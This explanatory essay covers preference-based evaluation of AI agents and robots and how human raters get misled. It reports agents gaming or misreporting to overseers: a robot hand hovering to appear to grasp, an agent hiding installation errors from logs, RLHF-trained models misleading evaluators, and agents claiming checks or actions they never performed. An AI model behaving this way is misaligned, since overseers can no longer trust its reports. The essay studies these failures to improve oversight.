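These users had an advantage over most raters because they knew what they had wanted the agent to do. To measure agreement, the researchers had three other people label a sample of 100 trajectories. Krippendorff's alpha, for which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for preference and 0.78 for correctness. Both are far above the 0.35 that Chang and colleagues found for records of customer-service agents. But these figures measure agreement among the three labellers, who may all have missed something the user cared about.

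The agents in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The relation between the columns is more interesting than the agents' ranking.

| Agent | Elo score | Votes | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
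| OpenCUA | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 266 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 504 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 432 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

The scores and correctness rates correlate at 0.98. The main exception is Operator, which ranks above two agents with higher correctness rates. But those two have only about 110 votes each, so chance could easily explain the mismatch.

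Wang and colleagues conclude that correctness is the main influence on preference. The table supports this, but it can't show how often users chose the correct run when only one was correct. It also suggests that correctness wasn't the only influence. Claude Sonnet 4's 330-point lead over GPT-4.1 implies that it would win 87% of their comparisons, but the formula above gives 72% if users always chose the correct run and split evenly otherwise. Users may also have preferred Claude's failed runs to GPT-4.1's, perhaps because more of Claude's were partially correct.

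That inference depends on how the researchers scored ties, which made up about a third of all votes. The 72% figure counts a tie as half a win for each agent. Their description could also mean that ties had no effect on the fit, in which case correctness alone could produce a win rate of about 92%. Counting the outcomes pair by pair in the published dataset would settle the question.

At the bottom of the table, most comparisons were between two failed attempts. If GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed independently of each other, both would have failed in 81% of their comparisons. The true share is probably higher, since both tend to fail on hard tasks. Their order therefore depends mainly on which failed attempts users preferred.

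### Why the same runs matter

Comparing a preference ranking with an existing benchmark is a poor substitute for checking the runs that raters saw. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, completed 60.1% of tasks on a version of OSWorld, a benchmark with scripted tests of success. Computer Agent Arena's users marked 41.8% of its runs correct. The users had set different tasks, so the lower figure doesn't mean that they judged the agent harshly.

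To see how much the tasks affected the ranking, Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 user tasks by their similarity to OSWorld, and checked its answers by hand. Only 207 were similar. When they calculated separate Elo scores for the similar and dissimilar tasks, the order of the agents changed, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the similar ones. A ranking from users' choices can therefore differ from a benchmark's ranking even if every user prefers the run that succeeds.

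### What else influenced the users

When users marked both runs correct, they did not consistently prefer the faster one. The preferred run took 1.15 fewer steps and 1.93 seconds less on average, but the differences varied widely.

Interaction seemed to matter more. Agents could pause to ask the user questions, and those that asked one or two won more often than those that asked none or many. Good questions might help agents succeed, or users might like being consulted. Better agents might also ask better questions but win for other reasons. Randomly preventing agents from asking questions in some runs would show whether questions help at all. Looking only at pairs in which both runs were correct would then help show whether users value questions for their own sake.

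Wang and colleagues measured visible self-correction by counting the steps in which an agent's written reasoning included words such as "retry", "mistake" or "adjust". Agents with more of these steps also won more often, while agents that repeated nearly identical actions won less often. But the self-correcting agents were correct more often too, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of correcting a mistake from the effect of finishing the task.

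Counting words can also count an agent's talk about a mistake as self-correction. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a password on a PDF file and for proof that it worked. The losing agent kept typing the password into a box that it had not activated. It wrote, "I've been repeating the same mistake over and over again." A word count would treat that step as self-correction, although the agent then did much the same thing again. The winning agent set the password, closed the file and reopened it to check.

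The researchers also studied 100 selected cases and report that users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it understood the request, made partial progress or tried to recover from its errors. In their main example, two agents had to replace every "challenges" in a document with "difficulties" and highlight the changes in red. The user marked both runs partially correct but still preferred one. Because the cases were selected, they don't show how common such choices are.

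Another experiment tested how much raters could tell from the start of a long run. The researchers cut 100 pairs to their first 15 steps and asked three people to judge them again. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.71. Early behaviour therefore seems to be a fairly good guide to which agent people will prefer, although some runs had probably finished by step 15. With so few pairs, chance alone would also have kept the correlation below 1.

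The correctness labels are not fully independent of the preferences, because the same user gave both on one form. A user who liked a run may have been more willing to call it correct. Suppose that in 100 pairs one run truly succeeded, and users preferred it in 70. In another 100 pairs both runs failed, but in 40 of these the user wrongly marked the preferred run as correct. The data would then contain 140 pairs with one "correct" run, and users would appear to have preferred it in 110, or 79%, instead of the true 70%. The labels would be more independent if other people or a program checked the final state of the computer.

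### Comparing robots in seven laboratories

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that control a real robot arm in pairs. Evaluators at seven universities ran 612 comparisons of seven policies, choosing the scene and the task themselves. A central server assigned two policies at random, and the evaluator saw only the addresses of the computers that ran them. The evaluator ran one policy, restored the scene as closely as possible and ran the other, then gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, stated a preference and explained it in writing.

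To check the resulting ranking, the researchers had the evaluator run the other five policies on the same task after each comparison and score their progress. This produced 4,284 runs. The researchers used the average progress scores to build a reference ranking, which they call the "oracle" ranking, and tested how closely methods that take less work matched it. One was a conventional evaluation from earlier work, which ran each policy 44 times on 17 fixed tasks.

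The rankings from pairwise comparisons matched the oracle much better than the conventional evaluation did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. But the conventional evaluation was at a disadvantage because it used different tasks from the oracle, while the comparisons used the same ones. Averaging the progress scores from the compared runs, without using the preferences, also matched the oracle well. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from testing the policies on hundreds of varied tasks, and would have appeared with either preferences or progress scores.

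The best match came from a model that connects preference to success. It sorts the comparisons into 60 hidden groups of tasks and estimates each policy's chance of solving a task in each group. If these chances are *q*₁ and *q*₂, the model takes

P(first policy preferred) = *q*₁ × (1 − *q*₂)

which is the chance that the first policy solves the task and the second doesn't. If two policies solve easy tasks 95% and 90% of the time, only the first succeeds in 9.5% of comparisons and only the second in 4.5%. Most comparisons on easy tasks therefore reveal little about which policy is better, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can't take into account.

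The model's success is mild evidence that these evaluators preferred runs that solved the task. However, the model has 420 adjustments for particular policies on particular groups of tasks, fitted to only 612 comparisons, so it could be fitting noise. A penalty on large adjustments limits this risk, but a test on new policies would be more convincing.

The oracle is also not fully independent of the preferences, because the same evaluators supplied both. For the two policies in each comparison, they scored the same runs they had just compared. An evaluator who disliked a hesitant robot could have given it a lower progress score as well as voting against it. Hiding the names prevents favouritism towards a laboratory, but it does not prevent an evaluator's preference from affecting the score.

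Atreya and colleagues report that evaluators' preferences and progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons, a rate that can't be calculated from the Computer Agent Arena table. Some of these disagreements were reversals, in which the evaluator preferred the policy with less progress. In others, the evaluator preferred one policy even though the progress scores were equal. Studies should report the two kinds separately because they have different implications.

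Evaluators explained why they preferred one robot in some of the pairs with equal scores. In one pair, both robots moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it on the way and had to pick it up again. In another, both put a cup on the table, but then one returned to its starting position while the other kept grabbing the cup. A third evaluator preferred decisive movements to those of a robot that had nearly solved the task "by chance after multiple attempts".

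### An agent leaderboard without pairwise votes

In June 2026 Arena, a company known for ranking chatbots by pairwise votes, launched an agent leaderboard that doesn't use them. Arena says that people now give agents a wider range of more complex tasks, and that it wanted an evaluation that would scale with usage and capability. It also says the new method can combine several kinds of feedback and separate the effects of an agent's components. Arena doesn't give the unreliability of votes as a reason for the change, and most of its other leaderboards still use pairwise votes.

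Arena says that a user in its agent mode works with one agent in a single thread, sometimes for hundreds of turns. For each session, Arena randomly chooses the agent's *orchestrator*, the main language model, which decides which tools to use. The company plans to randomise other components, such as the tools and the instructions that every agent receives, but the leaderboard so far ranks only orchestrators.

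Because the choice is random, each model should receive a similar mix of users and tasks. The effect of a model on any measure of success is then a simple difference:

effect = average result with this model − average result across all models

If users confirm success in 64% of tasks with one model and in 60% on average, that model's effect is +4 percentage points. Arena calculates this effect for several measures, which it calls signals, and averages the results.

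The signals changed considerably in the first six months. On November 18, 2026, Arena described the current version, the Agent Arena Index, which gives four signals equal weight.

| Signal at launch | What it measured | In the November index |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | Renamed "task completion" |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | Kept |
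| Steerability | Whether the agent fixes a mistake after a correction | Kept, with new scoring since September |
| Bash recovery | How quickly the agent recovers from a failed command | Replaced in October by "bash reliability" |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Not included |

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains the two scoring changes, and its reasons matter to anyone designing a measure of success. Both old scores were based only on cases in which something had gone wrong. An agent therefore earned no credit for avoiding mistakes, and making more of them gave it more chances to earn credit by recovering.

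Suppose users correct model X in 5 of 100 tasks, and it fixes 2 of the mistakes. They correct model Y in 40 of 100 tasks, and it fixes 32. The old steerability score, the share of corrected mistakes that a model fixed, would favour Y by 80% to 40%, although Y left 8 mistakes unfixed and X only 3. Randomly assigning the models makes all of X's tasks comparable with all of Y's, but the tasks on which X fails may still be much harder than those on which Y fails. The new steerability score covers every turn that Arena can judge, and Arena now measures failed commands as a share of all commands.

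The index is not an independent check on people's preferences either, because task completion and praise are both users' opinions. A user may approve work that the agent only claims to have finished. Arena reported in October that even leading models sometimes claimed to have performed checks they hadn't. Bash reliability depends less on the user, but an agent can run every command without error and still build the wrong thing.

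Giving up pairs also makes the comparison noisier, because one agent may get easier tasks by luck. Reliably distinguishing a 65% success rate from a 60% one takes about 1,470 independent tasks per model. Arena has enough data for this, with more than 160,000 tasks counted in one week, but a laboratory with a few hundred robot runs can't reliably detect a difference that small.

### When raters prefer the better process

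If a rater prefers one of two successful runs because the agent worked more carefully, a success measure still scores the runs as a tie. A preference between two successful runs may be noise or useful information, depending on the rater's reason for it.

How an agent performs a task can help predict whether it will succeed next time. Suppose one robot succeeds in 80% of attempts and another in 30%, and both happen to succeed while the rater is watching. Both runs get the same success score. A rater who sees the second robot fumble and chooses the first has noticed a real difference in reliability. Choosing this way is close to the regret rule, which leaves out luck.

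A researcher can test whether raters' preferences help to predict success by taking only pairs with equal outcomes and checking whether the preferred agent succeeds more often in other runs. If it doesn't, raters may be responding to style, or to something that matters for a different reason. The RoboArena data would suit this test because evaluators scored all seven policies on every task.

The way an agent performs a task can also matter even if it doesn't predict success. The robot that kept grabbing the cup got the same progress score as the other robot because it had already put the cup on the table, but people wouldn't want a robot that did this in their kitchen. An agent that completes a form but deletes a file along the way has caused damage. In such cases the success measure is incomplete, and raters' explanations can show the designer what to add.

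The strongest reason to call a preference an error is that the rater chose a failed run over a successful one. If a user asked for a password on a file, an agent that didn't set one failed, however thoughtfully it described its difficulties. Researchers should still read the rater's explanation before discarding the choice, because the successful agent may have done harm that the success check didn't cover.

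A single preference score hides these differences. Suppose agent A succeeds in 50% of tasks and B in 40%, but B wins 55% of their comparisons. B may be more pleasant to work with, do less damage or only look more competent. Atreya and colleagues recommend publishing both progress-based and preference-based rankings, which at least lets readers see the conflict.

A designer who needs a single ranking could rank the successful run higher when only one run in a pair succeeded, and use raters' choices for the remaining pairs. In the example of 200 pairs, this would overrule raters in 8 pairs and rely on them in 120. The rule depends on an accurate success check, because a run that passes the check by cheating would always rank above an honest failure.

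## When raters cannot see or judge what the agent did

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this as a policy that tricked its evaluators. The raters couldn't judge depth from that camera angle, so they rewarded the hovering, which was probably also easier to learn than a real grasp.

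OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Hiring more raters would not have helped, since all of them would have watched the same misleading footage.

### Choosing by what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues give a mathematical account of such failures in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, the agent passes through a sequence of states *s*, but the rater sees only the observations O(*s*), such as a video or a log. From these the rater forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence of states that could have produced them. The rater judges the run by its *apparent return*, which averages the true returns G of those sequences, weighted by the belief:

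G_obs(*s*) = sum over all *s*′ of B(*s*′ given O(*s*)) × G(*s*′)

The rater's choices follow the usual logistic formula, with the apparent return, G_obs, in place of the true return, G. A program built on the assumption that the rater saw everything will learn G_obs and treat it as G. More comparisons make its estimate of G_obs more precise but bring it no closer to G, so even with unlimited comparisons, training favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, when the designer wants the highest average true return, J.

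The raters' mistakes about a run can go in either direction:

overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaging these over all of a policy's runs gives the policy's two errors. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, usually the truly best one.

- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the policy more than the reference, and it looks better to them. Its average E⁺ and its J_obs are both higher.
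- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the policy less than the reference, but it is actually worse. Its average E⁻ and its J are both lower.

"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater, whether or not the agent intends it. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

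They prove that if the same state always produces the same observation, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so its difference is larger. It must therefore have a higher average E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average E⁻, which is overjustification.

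### An agent that hides its errors

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Raters see only the log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. Such a failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5 because the designer dislikes hidden failures.

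A log that shows only the driver is ambiguous. The agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of −5. If a rater thinks these are equally likely, the rater expects a return of −2. A log that shows a failure has a return of −4, so the rater prefers the driver-only log 88% of the time. If the agent did hide a failure, a rater who knew that would prefer the log that shows the failure 73% of the time.

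The table gives average returns for two cases. In the first, the installation works half the time, and raters who see a silent log put the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. In the second, the installation works 10% of the time, and raters put that chance at 90%.

| After installing the driver | Case 1, true | Case 1, apparent | Case 2, true | Case 2, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
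| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should show errors, but hiding them looks better to raters. They overestimate the policy of hiding errors by 1.5 points on average, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation. Raters would favor showing errors only if they were more than 83% sure that a failure had occurred when the log showed no errors.

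In the second case the agent should stop after installing the driver, but raters who suspect hidden errors rate stopping very poorly. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because the visible error messages prove that the agent hid nothing. This behaviour is called overjustification. Making the raters more trusting wouldn't help, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping. An agent that stops always leaves the ambiguous log, while one that hides errors leaves it only when the installation fails.

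Lang and colleagues tested this example by training on simulated raters, and the learned policy changed at the level of suspicion they had calculated. Their model keeps raters' beliefs fixed, but real raters might become more suspicious as they discovered the trick. A perfect reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would judge it correctly on average, but no rater is in that position. These beliefs are about what has already happened. Raters' expectations of the agent's future ability can also distort their choices.

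### Seeing everything and still misjudging it

A second camera would have exposed the robot hand, but a fuller view would not help a rater who can already read every line of a mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. Lang and Forré (2025) treat this as a separate problem in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The rater has the whole record but lacks the skill to work out the features that matter. Lack of time has much the same effect.

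The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own test cases. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could calculate how often the evaluators were wrong.

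None of the training rewards measured correctness directly. For the questions, the researchers used one reward model fitted to people's judgements of the same kind of task and another fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before | After | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
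|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. When the researchers trained on correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

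These evaluators judged whether a single output was correct. They didn't compare outputs, and no agent was acting over time, so the result applies to comparisons of agents only by inference. When only one program in a pair is correct, a rater who thinks both are will choose based on something else, such as length or style. At the error rates above, that could happen in almost half of such pairs. Seeing the programs side by side might help raters notice the error, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

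### Does the result hold up?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The training program cut the passages so short that, by a language model's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. As a result, the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward models were never given the passage, so they couldn't have recognised the right answer.

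They then reran the training with the general reward, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they returned to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators also lack the time to check long texts, but the original paper didn't mention this.

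Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so the error rates in the table still measure how people judged those outputs. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such misleading outputs. It also makes the question-answering result look more like the robot hand example, because a reward model without the passage can only reward an argument for sounding right. The programming result is less certain, because the training program also cut off about a third of the programming problems and nobody has retrained that model with the full text.

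*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training a model on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. The training also made empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, weasel words and unverified claims more common on the Marketplace benchmark. This shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but not that the raters believed what they read.

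### People checking agents' work

Two studies from 2026 tested people on work done by agents, though neither asked them to choose between two runs. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete small Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that passed all the automatic checks participants could run. The researchers warned participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code, yet participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

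Programming skill helped, but even advanced programmers resolved only 57% of the defects. Intermediate programmers resolved 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, but repairing it also took time.

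In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent. Participants could read a full record of its actions, with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed the estimate.

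In a second experiment, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the steps encouraged this, and participants using it recognized only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, the figure was 65%, though the tasks also differed between the two displays. Raters comparing two runs could make the same mistake, preferring the one whose process looks more sensible when its error is only better hidden.

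### Showing raters more

The obvious remedy is to show raters what they missed. A second camera is easy to add in a simulation, and on a real robot a contact sensor could show whether the hand is touching the ball. But this only works if the designer knows about the blind spot, and the agent may still find another.

Logs can also be misleading. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed that it had added two. Raters should therefore see records from the environment, such as the final contents of the cart, as well as the agent's description of its actions.

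People may also not read everything available to them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 software developers who said they oversaw agents through spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface around requirements and assumptions to make review easier. In a final test with 12 people, the interface helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

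Raters can agree closely when they have detailed records and a rubric. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI judged runs of computer-use agents. They had the full action history, screenshots and written rules for each item. Two annotators agreed on whether the agent had completed the task in 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88, though both could still have made the same mistakes.

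### Modelling what the rater saw

If raters can't be shown the missing information, the program can try to account for its absence. Suppose a rater praises the robot hand because they believe it is holding the ball. Lang and Forré propose crediting the praise to what the rater believed had happened. The program would then learn to reward grasping, but it would not reward this attempt, because the simulator's data show that the hand was only hovering.

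Inferring what the rater values requires knowing what the rater believed, but Lang and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of those beliefs may not be enough. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were switched off. We can therefore infer from the rater's choices only an average value for the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with errors switched off, and undervalues ordinary success enough to keep the average the same, fits all the choices perfectly, but an agent trained on it would hide its errors.

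Lang and colleagues tested the approach in four simulated settings, two with the CUDA task and two with a similar one. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three settings. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the rater's choices in that setting did not determine the reward. The program also had the simulated rater's exact beliefs, which nobody has for a real person. But when the rater's choices determine the returns up to a constant, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in what the program learns.

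Lang and Forré try to make the method more practical by describing a rater's belief as a list of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", because people don't form probabilities over every possible history. They also suggest using large AI models to represent those features, so that nobody has to list them by hand. Their paper is theoretical, and this suggestion is still untested.

### Specialists for a sample

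Specialists are usually too expensive to judge every pair, but they can check some. Suppose ordinary raters judge 1,000 pairs, and a specialist with full logs and plenty of time rejudges a random 100 of them. If the specialist overturns 15 choices, the raters' error rate is about 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 23%. The sample has to include pairs on which all the raters agreed, because a misleading view of what the agent did can lead them all to the same wrong choice.

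The specialist also needs better information than the raters had. A robotics expert who watched the hand from the same camera could have made the same mistake. Specialists can still be wrong, since even the advanced programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues left 43% of the defects unresolved.

Lang and colleagues mention the related option of combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. The best mix depends on how much each costs and how often the cheap judgements are wrong.

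### Pairs with known answers

Researchers can measure raters' errors directly by including pairs whose right answer they already know. For the robot hand, they could pair a real grasp with a hand hovering in front of the ball, both filmed from the usual camera, and use the simulator's record of contact to determine the right answer. For a coding agent, they could pair a working program with a copy that contains a planted defect. Unlike the obvious pairs used to catch inattentive raters, these should be as hard to judge as the agent's real failures. Raters shouldn't know which pairs are tests.

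If raters choose wrongly on 30 of 100 such pairs, their error rate on that kind of failure is about 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 40%. Separate rates for each kind of failure are more useful than an overall rate, because raters may spot every dropped object but miss every false grasp.

When raters judge single runs, the test set needs both successes and failures. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) mixed 30 failed agent runs with 10 successful ones as decoys, and asked a language model and a person with a software background to find the mistakes. The language model found no mistakes in the decoys, but it also found none in 11 of the failed runs, so a test with only successful runs would have given it a perfect score.

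Knowing how often raters make mistakes isn't enough to correct the scores. Suppose agent A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and raters choose wrongly 20% of the time. If errors are equally likely whichever agent is better, A's true share, meaning the share of comparisons it should have won, is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 67%. But if A hides its failures and every error favours A, its true share is only 40%, and B is the better agent. Researchers therefore need to record which kind of behaviour benefits from raters' mistakes, as well as the error rate.

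Known-answer pairs can also help train raters. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three. The share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the gain. Any extra vigilance may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

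The main weakness of this method is that researchers can plant only the failures they have thought of. Training may produce others, and raters who do well on the planted defects could still miss those. The results of Wen and colleagues also suggest that raters' error rate can be far higher after the agent is trained than before. Researchers should keep adding pairs based on the current agent's behaviour, using runs in which a specialist or a sensor has established what happened.

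## Training an agent on the comparisons

Training pushes an agent towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly, including behaviour nobody has compared. Rare errors in the reward model can therefore matter much more than its average accuracy suggests.

Suppose a walking robot could learn any of 1,000 gaits, and the reward model puts 990 of them in the right order. The other ten end in a fall, but the model scores them above all the rest. Only 2% of randomly chosen pairs include one of these ten, so the model is right about at least 98% of pairs, but a robot that maximises the score will still learn a gait that ends in a fall.

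*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between how accurately a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how accurately it does so for the optimised policy. A test on recorded pairs measures only the first kind of accuracy.

### Crowd labels against computed labels

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained three policies for each of three tasks, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to stand, walk or run. The first policy used a reward model learned from a crowd's choices. The second used a reward model learned from choices that a program computed from the task's written reward, and the third used the written reward directly.

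Training lasted 500,000 steps. The researchers collected ten rounds of comparisons, one every 20,000 steps, with the last at step 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs, and the majority answer became the label. The reward model then learned from 100 of those pairs. Altogether, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers.

Each score below is a policy's return under the written reward divided by the return of the policy trained directly on that reward, so a score of 1 means the two policies did equally well.

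| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round | Computed | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Computed | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on the crowd's labels and policies trained on computed labels performed about equally well until the comparisons ended, after which those trained on computed labels pulled ahead. Agreement among the raters had risen from a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

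In the first round, when agreement was poor, the crowd's labels had worked better than the computed ones. After 20,000 more steps of training, the agent scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for standing, walking and running with the crowd's labels, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 with the computed labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. The crowd called many pairs equal, while the program always picked a winner, even between two robots that were moving more or less at random.

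Selecting pairs on which raters agreed did not reliably help either. The researchers tested this with the first round's pairs.

| 100 pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the pairs that annotators agreed on least clearly gave the worst results. Random pairs gave better results than the pairs with the most agreement on two tasks, and the difference on the third was within the noise. Pairs that everyone finds easy may teach the model little about judging close ones.

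Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people guide an agent less well once its behaviour is near the target, because the remaining differences are hard to judge. The rise in agreement among raters is hard to reconcile with this explanation, and elsewhere Metcalf and colleagues take that rise as a sign that comparing had become easier. The explanation fits the standing task least well. In the later rounds, raters agreed strongly on most standing pairs, yet their choices matched the written reward less often than on the other two tasks, and standing also had the largest gap in scores. Perhaps people shared an idea of good standing that the written reward doesn't include.

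The experiment can't show whether the robot trained on the crowd's comparisons was worse or just different, because the researchers graded every policy with the same written reward that had produced the computed labels. A robot that stood in a way people liked better would still have lost points. Having new raters compare the final policies would have settled the question.

The timing of the gap also fits more than one explanation. The gap opened when the comparisons stopped, after which the policies trained for another 310,000 steps on reward models that received no new labels. Raters may have struggled with the last pairs, or the reward models trained on their labels may have extrapolated less well to later behaviour. Continuing the comparisons until training ended would help to separate these explanations. The two groups of policies also produced different clips after the first round,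 so the people and the program were no longer labelling the same material.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, found similar shortfalls. A simulated hopping robot, again graded with the written reward, earned a return of about 1,000 when trained on reward models fitted to people's judgements, compared with 2,540 when trained on the written reward itself. They also tried a loss function that largely ignores choices to which the model gives a very low probability, which are often mistakes, but this closed only part of the gap. The robot's return was 1,011, compared with 991 for the usual cross-entropy loss. On a moon-landing task, successful landings rose from 50% to 70%, though that could be chance, and the written reward gave 100%.

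### Which step decided the choice

A single choice between two long runs doesn't show which step mattered. This is called the *credit assignment* problem. If a robot grasps a cup well but drops it on the way to a shelf, and that run loses the comparison, the program lowers the reward for every step of the run, including the grasp.

More comparisons help identify what people are judging, but long runs contain many irrelevant details that can match their choices by chance. Suppose that in ten of 100 pairs, one of the two runs includes a dropped cup, and that run always loses. An irrelevant detail, such as a shadow on the table, that also appears in just one run in each of ten pairs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in the losing run every time. If the videos contain thousands of such details, several will probably fit the choices as well as the drop does.

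Shorter clips contain fewer false leads but may end before anyone can tell whether an action helped. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) kept the long recordings. Their agents moved around a simulated house, carrying out a person's instructions and answering questions. Two five-minute sessions could involve completely different tasks and would have been difficult to compare, so raters watched one session at a time and marked wherever the agent made progress or suffered a setback. They made about 14 marks per session, and 5.1 million in all.

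The researchers' *inter-temporal Bradley-Terry* method treats each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same run. A neural network gives a score *U*(*t*) to everything that has happened up to time *t*. If a rater marks progress between an earlier time *t*₁ and a later time *t*₂, the model takes this as a preference for the later moment:

P(later moment preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*U*(*t*₂) − *U*(*t*₁))))

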